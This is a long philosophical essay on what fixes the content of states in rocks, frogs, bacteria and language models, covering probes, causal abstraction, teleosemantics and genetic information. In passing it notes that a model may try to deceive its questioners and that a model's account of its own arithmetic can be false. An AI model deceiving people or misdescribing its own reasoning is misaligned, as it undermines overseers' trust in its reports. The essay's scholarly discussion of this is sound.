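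Another commenter objected that outputs alone can't tell us what a program believes, because different beliefs can explain the same outputs under different assumptions about how irrational the program is. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find the program's true beliefs, but it matters less for Christiano, whose supervisor has to match every reasonable set of beliefs.

### The rock that runs every program

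The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already used unrestricted ascription to argue, in *Representation and Reality* (1988), that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996) illustrates the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* with an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

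Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. It is never in the same physical state twice, because gravity and radiation from its surroundings keep changing it. Call its condition during the first minute s₁, during the second s₂, and so on up to s₇. Now let "A" mean that the rock is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and let "B" mean that it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. So if implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, rocks have minds.

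Some critics complain that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is not a natural state. Chalmers thought this complaint was hard to make precise, and objected instead that the rock reproduces only a single run of the automaton. A real implementation would go from A to B whenever it was in A, however it got there. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have done something else. The automaton may also have a rule that C leads to D. If it never reaches C on this run, nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule.

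Chalmers then showed that this isn't enough to solve the problem. The rock meets the stricter conditions for every automaton without inputs if it contains a clock (any part that reliably runs through a series of states) and a dial (any part that stays where it is put). Inputs make the conditions harder to meet, since the system must also respond correctly to inputs it might have received but didn't. But if we add a dial and a record of inputs to a machine that prints 0 whatever we type, it implements an automaton that checks whether each input is prime and then prints 0 either way.

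His solution was to require that the automaton's states have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and each must change in response to the others as the automaton's rules specify. Very few objects have the right structure for a complicated automaton of this kind, and rocks presumably don't.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, relied on a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every such object reproduces one run. Whether this is enough depends on what we are ascribing. It is hard to see how something a brain would have done, but didn't do, could affect what its owner feels now. But a man who believes that a bridge is unsafe would refuse to cross it, and this is part of having the belief, even if he never goes near the bridge. So Chalmers's appeal to what would have happened is more convincing for belief than for consciousness.

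### The same problem in real networks

Researchers who look for algorithms inside neural networks face a version of Putnam's problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes that a network implements an algorithm if we can match parts of the network's state to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. Like Chalmers's account, this one depends on what the system would do, which we can test by experiment in a neural network.

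Suppose a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply the name. A simple algorithm would record whether the giver came first or second in the pair, then answer with the other name. To test whether the model uses this algorithm, researchers run it on a sentence with the two names in reverse order and copy the activations that are thought to record the giver's position into its run on the original sentence. If the model now answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would with the position flipped, the proposed match between model and algorithm has passed the test.

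*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test is empty if the matching rule can be as complicated as we like. Under fairly mild assumptions, *any* algorithm then matches any network that does the task. In the paper's experiments, a complicated rule gave a perfect score on the names task even for untrained language models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, so the score came from the rule, not the models. With only linear rules, which do little more than rotate the space of activations, the score came close to perfect only in a fully trained model.

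So we can avoid the trivial result by allowing only simple rules. But networks may store some information in more complicated ways, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

An algorithm can also fit a network too well. Suppose a network compares pairs of shapes and wrongly treats one particular pair as identical. An algorithm that included this mistake would fit perfectly, but then the network would be following its algorithm exactly, and we couldn't say that it had misrepresented anything. As Geiger and colleagues point out, we can call this an error only if we prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly worse. We needed the same preference with Dennett's row of black squares, since we can call a dot "stray" only after we choose to describe the picture as squares.

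### What a probe can find

Claims that a network "knows" something often rest on a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact from the network's activations. But a probe can find information that the network never uses. If the activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe can learn to work out anything that follows from it. For example, a network might keep the digits of 113,327 only to copy them later. A probe could learn to tell from those digits that the number is prime, even though the network never computes this.

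*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to detect this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language network, to identify parts of speech. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them itself. They called the difference in accuracy between the two tasks the probe's selectivity.

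| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech almost equally well, but the large one can learn nearly anything, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Using random labels as a control also has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels can't be in the activations. Activations that identify a word also identify its label, once we know which label each word has. The control also has to preserve any shortcut available to the main probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a model's intermediate states would lead to a correct answer when copied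 elsewhere. Earlier states did so more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how early a state was. The paper therefore trained the control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than their controls.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is easy to extract. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens, which is also easy to get wrong. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing the one direction a probe has found doesn't test whether the network needs the information, because another copy may remain.

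### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, combine several such tests. They hold that a representation in a language model is more like a belief the better it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires the probe to be right about most claims the model ought to know. If the model's beliefs were mostly false, they wouldn't explain why it does so well. But a probe can also be accurate by detecting something that only coincides with truth in the test set, as one trained by Azaria and Mitchell apparently did. It scored over 80% on a set of common facts with no negative sentences, but its accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "penguins cannot fly".

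A coherent probe should classify "umbrellas don't help keep people dry" as false. It should also classify "umbrellas help keep people dry and Paris is in France" the same way if we swap the two halves. Coherence isn't sufficient either, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" would pass nearly as well as one that tracks "this is true".

Uniformity means that the same probe should work for statements about umbrellas, cities and numbers. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against this, since the direction that separated true from false seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for our convenience, because a network could track truth in different ways for different subjects. But the requirement also rules out Putnam's trick, since we could find any beliefs we liked in a rock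 if we could use a different decoding rule for each sentence.

To test for use, we tell the model that it is raining and ask whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Then we push its representation of the umbrella sentence towards "false" and ask again. If it now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation was guiding its advice. Use is generally the hardest requirement to check, because we may not know whether a model is trying to inform us or deceive us, and true beliefs help equally with both.

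### A log of a network's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) has the more ambitious goal of a system that reads a network's internal states and keeps a running log of its propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A list of active concepts wouldn't be enough, because a network in which "earthquake" is active might believe that there has been an earthquake or might want one.

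Chalmers avoids arguing about whether AI systems have minds by allowing "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has representations and a goal in this sense. The log can therefore be useful to safety researchers whether or not its entries describe literal beliefs.

No existing method comes close to extracting a full set of beliefs from a neural network. Researchers have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and gives tourists directions for flying there. But the edited model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so whatever they changed was narrower than a belief. Probes have done better on a network that plays the board game Othello. They can identify which squares hold black or white pieces, and when researchers change a black piece to a white one in the activations, the network's moves change accordingly.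 But someone has to think of each claim in advance and know when it is true. Sparse autoencoders, which re-describe activations in terms of a few active units out of millions, don't need this guidance, but they mostly find concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than claims about them.

A log might also describe two networks in the same words even though they work differently and would behave differently in a new situation. Chalmers suggests recording the mechanism behind each entry as well. He concedes that an account of the algorithm will often predict behaviour better, but thinks it would leave out the system's reasons.

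A deeper difficulty is that incompatible sets of beliefs may fit equally well, as Dennett accepted for people. Christiano's supervisor could cover both readings of the chess program, but a log has to record its goal as either winning or playing like a human. We could give the program a position where no human would find the winning move. If it plays the move a human would play, it may be imitating people, or it may be trying to win and believe that this move is best.

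## Functional and teleological criteria for having content

A chess program that misses a win by playing the move a person would play has blundered if its goal was to win, but not if its goal was to play like a person. We can't tell from its behaviour which goal it had, but we might be able to tell from how its developers trained it. If they rewarded it for winning, missing the win was a mistake.

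A state that represents something must be able to misrepresent it, so a theory of content has to explain what would make the state wrong. Some theories base content on what the state correlates with, and others on what it does in the system now. Teleological theories, also called teleosemantics, base it on what natural selection, learning or a designer produced the state to do.

### Why correlation leaves no room for error

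Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. The simplest theory of content extends this to the mind, so that a belief means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives an example in which a small fox causes Joan to believe that there is a cat, a belief that cats usually cause. On this theory, her belief means "there is a cat or a small fox", which is true. Anything else that might fool her would also be part of what the belief means, so she could never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

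Requiring a strong correlation instead of a perfect one doesn't solve the problem. If cats cause Joan's belief 95 times and small foxes cause it five times, the belief goes with cats 95% of the time but with cats-or-small-foxes 100% of the time, so the disjunction is the better match. Correlation also can't determine which link in a causal chain a state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that the brain activity a dog causes also correlates with the light the dog reflects and with the image on the retina.

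In Fred Dretske's version of the informational theory, a state indicates that there is a cat only if, under the right background conditions, it makes certain that there is one, so no state can indicate something false. To explain how a representation can be false, Dretske concluded that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, since things often fail to perform their functions.

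### What a state does now

Functional-role theories identify a state by its causes, the other states it leads to and the behaviour it produces. This approach works well for the word "and". Someone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers A and B separately from "A and B", means *and* by the word, and there seems to be nothing more to its meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept this account for logical words but not for most others, because relations between words don't connect the word "cat" to cats.

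Defining a thing's function as whatever it now does again makes error hard to explain. The pineal gland secretes the hormone melatonin, but on this definition a damaged gland that secretes nothing doesn't have that function, so it isn't malfunctioning. Similarly, if small foxes now make Joan think "cat" and put out a saucer of milk, then responding to small foxes is part of that mental state's role, so her thought isn't a mistake.

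One reply is to define the role by what is typical of such states, but damage to the pineal gland wouldn't be healthy even if a disease caused it in most people. Another reply is that Joan would correct herself if she went closer. We often discover mistakes this way, but people also talk themselves out of true beliefs, so we still need to know which of her judgements to trust.

### What a state is for

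Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. On the most popular theory of biological function, this history makes pumping the heart's function. A heart that can no longer pump still has that function, and by that standard it is failing. Searle thought any such standard exists only from our point of view. Teleosemanticists answer that they mean only the ordinary biological distinction between working and malfunctioning, and that no "ought" follows from it.

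*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023) defines standard teleosemantics as the view that content depends on biological function and function depends on history. In most versions, that history can be either evolution or learning.

Dretske applied his theory to ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which for these bacteria is also downwards, into mud that is low in oxygen. Oxygen is deadly to them, so a bar magnet held above them can kill them by drawing them up into water with more oxygen. This looks like misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free mud, but not if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Dretske suggested at first that only a creature that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing has states with definite content. That would rule out errors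 by senses that work from birth.

Ruth Millikan based a state's content on how the rest of the system uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers only when there was danger, so the splash means danger, even if many splashes are false alarms. Karen Neander instead based content on what the system evolved to respond to. Nicholas Shea added that the behaviour must be robust, meaning that several kinds of input can produce it in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes narrowly does.

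### What the frog's state means

A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. These are usually flies, but it will also snap at a pellet. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends that people who study networks distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle here is the nerve activity that triggers the snap, and philosophers mostly agree about that. They disagree about what it means:

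| If the state means... | A pellet goes past | A small, edible black beetle goes past | A brain-damaged frog snaps at its own leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| "small, dark, moving thing" (Neander) | Right | Right | Wrong |
| "frog food" (Millikan) | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| "fly" (Manolo Martínez) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Millikan argued that snapping helped ancestral frogs only when it fed them. Neander replied that a frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, and evolution can't have selected them for a sensitivity they never had. She also answered the problem of the causal chain by arguing that the frog's state is about the object because the frog responds to reflected light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

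Critics of Millikan's theory point out that an infected fly doesn't help a frog, and neither does a healthy one if a crow is nearby. On her theory, the frog's state should then mean "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan answered that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries such specific information. Her answer seems weak, because most flies are healthy and have no crow near them, so a dark speck is nearly as good a sign of safe food as of food.

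Paul Pietroski imagined a harder case, in which a mutation gives some colour-blind animals, the kimu, a brain state that red things cause. These kimu like the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would run to it, and they might not recognise a snorf in front of them. Millikan accepted this implication of her theory. On Neander's theory, the state means red.

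Part of the disagreement is about what we want to explain. Reading the state of a frog's detector as "small, dark, moving thing" better predicts what the frog will snap at next, while reading it as "food" better explains why frogs have such a detector. Dennett accepted that there is no fact about which one the state means.

### A man and a file with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical copy of him. Richmond, in *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, imagines asking this Swampman whether he would rather keep a steady job prowling swamps or risk a career in philosophy. Swampman would weigh the options sensibly. But nothing in him has a history of selection or learning, so on the standard teleological theory he has no beliefs about either job.

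Many people find this absurd. If Swampman has the same sensations as Davidson, it can seem to him that something is red, and that already looks like a state with content.

Millikan and Neander replied that our intuitions about Swampman are no guide to what belief is. In 1700 it was natural to think that there could be water without H₂O, but there couldn't. Some things also obviously depend on history. An exact copy of your daughter that formed in a swamp would not be your daughter. Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, argues that the case isn't even the start of an objection, because he takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, responded with a version of the argument that uses only real organisms.

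Other accounts don't depend on history. Bence Nanay counts something as a trait's function if doing it *would* help the organism survive and reproduce. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* proposes that Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can explain them well as optimised to match the world, as we explain a grandmaster's moves by a desire to win. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance.

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the thought experiment to a language model. Developers train one model in the normal way. Another starts with random weights, as all models do, and these happen to be exactly the trained model's weights. For a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is about 1 in 10 to the power of 337 billion if every bit is a coin toss. The two files are identical and give the same answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the trained model's states can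 be about the world and the other's can't, because nothing makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. (A copy of the trained file is a different matter, since its numbers are what they are because of the training.)

If they are right, the experiments in the previous section can't establish content by themselves. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both files, so a researcher would also need to know where the files came from. On a functional-role theory she wouldn't need to know this, because the files either have the same content or both have none.

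The models' histories explain how each came to be reliable. The trained model gives Canberra as the capital of Australia because training corrected its errors about such facts, while the chance model does so by luck. But someone who knew that the files were identical would have no reason to trust one model more than the other.

The verdict may not matter for long, because Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even a little further training would start to give the chance model's states functions. Oddly, if the model already answered well, that training might barely change its weights, yet its states would gain a meaning they had lacked.

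### Does training count as selection?

Natural selection works on populations, in which some variants leave more offspring than others. The usual training algorithm, gradient descent, works on one network. It calculates which small change to the weights would most reduce the error and makes that change:

w → w − η∇L

Here w stands for the weights, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for a small number that sets the step size.

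Gradient descent is closer to evolution than it seems, although it looks more like engineering. Suppose we make small random changes to the weights of a single network, and are more likely to keep a change if it reduces the error. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) proves that as the changes become very small, this procedure becomes equivalent to gradient descent with some added noise. So if keeping good mutations counts as selection, gradient descent comes very close to selection.

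*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) argues that gradient descent meets three conditions for selection: the weights vary, better settings last longer, and each step is small. The algorithm steers the variation towards lower error, so the variation isn't random. The paper argues that this still counts as selection, because animal breeders also steer variation and we call what they do selection.

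According to teleosemantics, whether a state has content depends on whether it is there because of what it did. Many states in a trained network meet this condition, but training can also leave by-products that don't, like the noise a heart makes, and a probe may detect these too.

### Text or world

Even if training gives a network's states functions, those functions might concern only text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this problem with two castaways who send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one castaway. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the neural network version the vector grounding problem. It is the problem of explaining how lists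 of numbers could be about things in the world, and not just about other lists of numbers, without a person to interpret them.

They answer that a model's connection to fires is causal and historical. People who had seen fires wrote about them, and the model learned from what they wrote. This connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they can think about even though they know about it only from others.

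The historical part is harder, because predicting the next token is a task about text. If a web page claims that the moon landing was a hoax, pretraining rewards the model for predicting "hoax". Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining can still select for states that track the world. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model that tracks the situation can predict many sentences without memorising each one. Their best example is the Othello network, which learned to track the board from lists of moves alone. They expect this to happen only in limited domains. Othello is also an unusually easy case, because the moves completely determine the board, while no list of sentences determines something like the weather.

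Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that language models' activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours closer together. Williams (2025) warns in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that such resemblances are easy to find. One may be a coincidence, or the activations may mirror how people use words, which in turn mirrors the world. A rat has cells that each respond to a particular place, and the connections between them mirror the layout of its surroundings. The cells plausibly form a map because the rat uses these connections to find its way, and gets lost if they are wrong. For a language model to represent colours in this way, its success at some task would have to depend on how well its activations match the real colours. Williams thinks this is possible, but finds it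 hard to see which tasks would qualify when the model only reads and writes text.

A similar caution applies to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models organise information in increasingly similar ways because they are all approaching the structure of reality. Landau and Keren object that similarity between two models doesn't establish what either represents. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, in which much of the similarity disappeared after the researchers corrected for bigger models producing more matches by chance.

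### What later training changes

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident about fine-tuning on human preferences. If the judges always prefer the more accurate of two answers, training favours internal states that help the model get facts right, and success depends on whether its answers match the world. A model that sometimes makes things up can still have such states, just as a frog that snaps at pellets can still represent food.

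The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that fine-tuning is a minor adjustment to an already impressive model, so it would be odd if fine-tuning gave content to a model that had none. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Many simple animals have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive text without having any.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, grants that training is selection and asks what it selects for. A frog that mistakes pellets for flies goes hungry, so the world corrects frogs directly. A language model is scored by a human rater who reads its answer. The rater knows the world, but the model receives only a judgement of the text, so Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from the rater. The comparison with uranium doesn't fully answer this objection,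 because people who learn about uranium from books have already dealt directly with metal, heat and illness, whereas everything a text-only model has is second-hand. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the model's content depends on people's, but deny that this makes it less real.

Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers soon change how they use "outside", because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. This shows that the model's states don't change when its environment does, but not that they lack content. A frog in a laboratory also keeps snapping at pellets as if they were flies, and teleosemanticists treat this as a standard case of misrepresentation.

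*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a more serious difficulty by arguing that pretrained states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe rather than towards the facts. If every rater believes the myth that we use only 10% of our brains, training will reward the model for repeating it. A frog that snaps at a pellet makes a mistake because pellets never fed frogs, but here the false answer earns the reward, so it's hard to see how this training could make the answer a mistake. When raters look up the facts, the truth helps explain which answers they reward, so a model's states might be about the world on some subjects and about people's opinions on others.

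Some training doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A developer can run a program the model wrote and reward the model if the program works, or train a robot on whether it picked up the cup. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training like the robot's could strengthen a model's connection to the world, but that giving the model a robot body without such training makes no difference. In SayCan, a language model plans a robot's actions but never learns from how they turn out, so controlling the robot doesn't add to what the model's states are about.

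### The thermostat and the language model

Philosophers developed most of these theories for animals, so applying them to machines means counting design and training as sources of function:

| What fixes content | Thermostat | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The metal strip indicates its own temperature and is never wrong, even with a lamp under it | Its states indicate features of text, and some features of the world, and are never wrong |
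| Current role | The state turns on the heat, which is too little to distinguish "the room is cold" from many other contents | Its states have rich roles, which are the same in the trained file and the chance file |
| Function | The state means "the room is too cold", and the lamp causes an error, but the function comes from the designer | Its states are about text, and about the world where getting the world right explains what training kept. The chance file's states mean nothing |
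| Function plus Shea's robustness | With only one kind of input, it represents nothing, like the plant that responds only to temperature | It responds to many kinds of input, so it can qualify |

The third row also applies to the sum 36 + 59. Training rewarded correct sums, so the states that track the two numbers plausibly have the function of tracking them. But pretraining rewarded the model for explaining addition as people do, and raters who read its explanation could not see how it had added. Ordinary training therefore did little to favor states whose function is to track the model's own method. The model's sentence about carrying the 1 is false, but there may be no internal state that had the function of getting this right and failed.

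## What genes can be said to know

Genes should be a good test of whether natural selection can give a state its content, because nobody designed them and biologists understand some of them down to the individual molecule. The genes that let *Escherichia coli* digest lactose are among the best understood. Around 1960, François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked out how the bacterium turns them on and off.

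### The lactose switch

Three genes lie side by side on the bacterium's DNA. One specifies β-galactosidase, the enzyme that splits lactose into two simpler sugars, and another specifies a protein that carries lactose into the cell. The cell does not need the third gene's product to digest lactose. Biologists call the three genes and the stretch of DNA that controls them the lactose operon.

To use the genes, the cell first copies them into messenger RNA, a step called transcription. An enzyme called RNA polymerase attaches just in front of the genes and moves along the DNA, building a strand of RNA with a matching sequence. Ribosomes then move along the messenger RNA three letters at a time, adding one amino acid to a growing chain for each triplet. The finished chain folds into a protein.

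When there is no lactose, a protein called the repressor sits on the DNA at the start of the operon and blocks transcription. It comes loose now and then, so the cell always has a few copies of the enzyme and the transporter. When lactose arrives, the transporters bring some into the cell, and the enzyme turns a little of it into a closely related sugar, allolactose. Allolactose, the inducer, fits into a pocket in the repressor and changes the repressor's shape, so that it detaches from the DNA. Transcription starts, and the cell soon has thousands of copies of the enzyme. Once the lactose is gone, the allolactose disappears too, and the repressor binds to the DNA again. A separate control keeps production low while the cell still has glucose, which it uses first.

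The repressor and the DNA sequence might both have content. While allolactose is bound to the repressor, the repressor's changed shape might mean that lactose is present. This shape is temporary, like a thermostat's reading, and the cell uses it to avoid making enzymes it doesn't need. The DNA sequence stays the same whether or not there is any lactose, so it can't indicate that lactose has arrived, but it might mean something like "make this enzyme". If the bacterium knows *that* lactose is present, the repressor holds that knowledge, while any knowledge of *how* to digest lactose is in the genes.

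### A false alarm

IPTG is a synthetic molecule that resembles allolactose but has a sulphur atom at the bond the enzyme would cut, so the enzyme can't digest it. It still fits the repressor's pocket and starts transcription. Biologists use it to make bacteria produce a protein on demand, by placing the gene for that protein behind the lactose switch. A bacterium in a solution with IPTG but no lactose makes thousands of copies of an enzyme that has nothing to digest, which slows its growth slightly.

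The switch can also fail to respond to real food. The enzyme can split phenyl-galactoside, another synthetic molecule, but phenyl-galactoside doesn't release the repressor. A normal bacterium can't grow on it alone, although a mutant with a broken repressor can.

This looks like an error, and on Millikan's theory it is one. The repressor's altered shape means that there is lactose to digest, because making the enzyme only ever helped when lactose was there. When IPTG causes that shape, it misrepresents what is present. On Neander's theory, the state is plausibly about molecules with the shape that the repressor evolved to respond to. IPTG's shape is close enough, so there is no error.

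Perhaps nothing in this system represents anything. IPTG may trigger the switch as a copied key opens a lock, with no deception involved. IPTG does make the switch fail to perform its function, but that doesn't show that the switch has misrepresented anything. Many drugs work by blocking an enzyme with a molecule it can't process, and nobody thinks the blocked enzyme has misrepresented the drug. Anyone who holds that the repressor is in error has to explain how it differs from the enzyme.

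### Information that selection put there

In *The Concept of Information in Biology*, the biologist John Maynard Smith (2000) compared a dark cloud with a weather forecast. We can infer from either that it will rain, but only the forecast has its form because it conveys this information. He argued that genes are like the forecast. A gene has its sequence because, in the past, that sequence produced a protein that helped organisms survive. He called this property intentionality, citing Dennett, and thought that natural selection was enough to produce it.

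An enzyme also has its form because of what it does, so Maynard Smith needed another criterion for carrying information. He used what Monod called *gratuité*, or gratuity. The repressor binds the inducer and the DNA at different sites, so chemistry doesn't dictate which molecule controls which genes. If it had been useful for the sugar maltose to turn on the lactose genes, a repressor that responds to maltose could have evolved. In this respect the inducer is like a word, which could have meant something else. Its effect also depends on a receiver that evolved to respond to it, whereas an enzyme acts directly on its target. Maynard Smith concluded that genes and regulatory proteins carry information, but enzymes do not.

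Maynard Smith's main argument used the example of a board game, Fox and Geese, in which four geese try to corner a fox. An engineer writes some rules for the geese, such as "keep in line", and uses a string of 0s and 1s to set the weight of each rule. She starts with random strings, keeps the ones that play best, copies them with small changes and repeats this until one always wins. If she had written the winning string herself, everyone would agree that it contained instructions. Since nobody could tell from the string and the geese's moves whether she had written it or it had evolved, he thought we should say that the evolved string contains instructions too.

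This argument is persuasive about what selection can achieve, but less persuasive about meaning. Searle could reply that the string the engineer wrote gets its meaning from her, and that the evolved string has none, however alike they look. History also matters to Maynard Smith, so it is a little odd for him to rest his case on two strings when nobody can tell which was written and which evolved.

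In *On the Theoretical Role of "Genetic Coding"*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2000) accepted much less, arguing that genes code only for the order of amino acids in a protein. The idea of a code is useful there because it helps explain how cells put long chains of amino acids in the right order using a template made of a different kind of molecule. Each triplet of bases specifies the same amino acid whatever its neighbours are. But genes don't code even for the protein's folded shape, although they affect it. Similarly, if you order an extra-large pizza knowing that this will make the delivery late, you haven't ordered a late delivery.

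Godfrey-Smith imagined genes made of protein to show how little depends on the genetic code. Before anyone knew what DNA did, some biologists had speculated that proteins might serve as templates for themselves. The cell would then store a sample of each protein and copy the sample when it needed more. Bacteria could still inherit the ability to digest lactose, and a repressor could still block the copying until lactose arrived, even though the stored β-galactosidase would be a sample of the enzyme and not a coded description of it.

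If he is right, the lactose genes code for some chains of amino acids, but not for "how to digest lactose" or "when lactose is present". The latter depends on regulation. He left open whether cells contain a program in some other sense.

### The parity objection

The philosopher Paul Griffiths disagreed with biologists' usual view that genes carry instructions and the environment merely provides the conditions for following them. In *Genetic Information* (2001), he objected that Maynard Smith's concept of information applies equally well to many things other than genes. Parents also pass on membranes, for example, and chemical tags on DNA that affect which genes are active. If selection favoured some of these for their effects on offspring, then by the same reasoning they carry information too. The parity thesis is the claim that genes and other causes of development don't fall neatly into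 two kinds.

The lactose operon also provides an example of inheritance without a difference in genes. In 1957 Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner grew bacteria in a concentration of inducer too low to turn on cells that were off. Cells that were already on stayed on, because they had enough transporters to keep pulling the inducer in. They passed transporters to their daughters, which also stayed on, and this continued for many generations. Two populations with the same DNA in the same liquid behaved differently because of what their ancestors had encountered. Whether the transporters carried information in Maynard Smith's sense depends on whether selection favoured this kind of memory, which is hard to establish.

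Arbitrariness doesn't distinguish genes either. Sahotra Sarkar had used it to defend their special status, and Stegmann (2009), in *DNA, Inference, and Information*, replied with the example of *Proserpinaca palustris*, a marsh plant that grows feathery leaves when days are short and broader ones in the air when days are long. Under different selection pressures, the plant could have evolved the opposite response, so day length is as arbitrary a signal as any inducer, even though it isn't a gene. Stegmann thought the underlying difficulty was that people want genetic information to be capable of error and also want only genes to have it, and theories that meet one of these demands tend not to meet the other.

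Griffiths later gave genes some of their status back. Stotz and Griffiths, in *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information*, propose measuring how precisely a cause controls its effect:

specificity = I(do(C); E)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. E is the effect, and do(C) means someone has set the cause C deliberately. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to add lactose. From the result, we know whether the cell will make the enzyme, which is one bit of information. Now suppose she rewrites the enzyme's gene, choosing freely among the 20 amino acids at each of about 1,000 positions. Her choices determine the chain completely, which comes to 1,000 × log₂ 20, or about 4,300 bits.

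By this measure, DNA controls the cell's proteins far more finely than lactose does. In animals and plants, though, other molecules have some of the control, because they cut and edit the messenger RNA before the ribosomes translate it. Nothing counts as an error under this measure either, because a scrambled gene that yields a useless chain specifies that chain just as precisely as a working gene specifies the enzyme. This kind of information is therefore a poor candidate for knowledge.

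### Inherited representations

The philosopher Nicholas Shea defends a richer kind of genetic content. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* (Shea, 2012) discusses the purple-throated carib, a Caribbean hummingbird. Males grow bills that fit one species of flower, and females grow longer, curved bills that fit another. A chick's bill takes its shape without any contact with the flowers, so Shea asks how the bird "knows" what bill to grow. He answers that selection produced the match by making genes for well-fitting bills more common.

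Shea also requires a "consumer", a system whose function is to respond to different representations by producing different results. Hearts and legs don't meet this requirement. Honeybees act as consumers when they watch another bee's dance and fly off in the direction it indicates. For genes, the consumer is the machinery that turns DNA into an organism, and Shea argues that the whole DNA system evolved to pass traits down the generations. He accepts that other channels of inheritance can carry content, but only if passing on traits is their function. Ordinary environmental causes such as temperature don't qualify.

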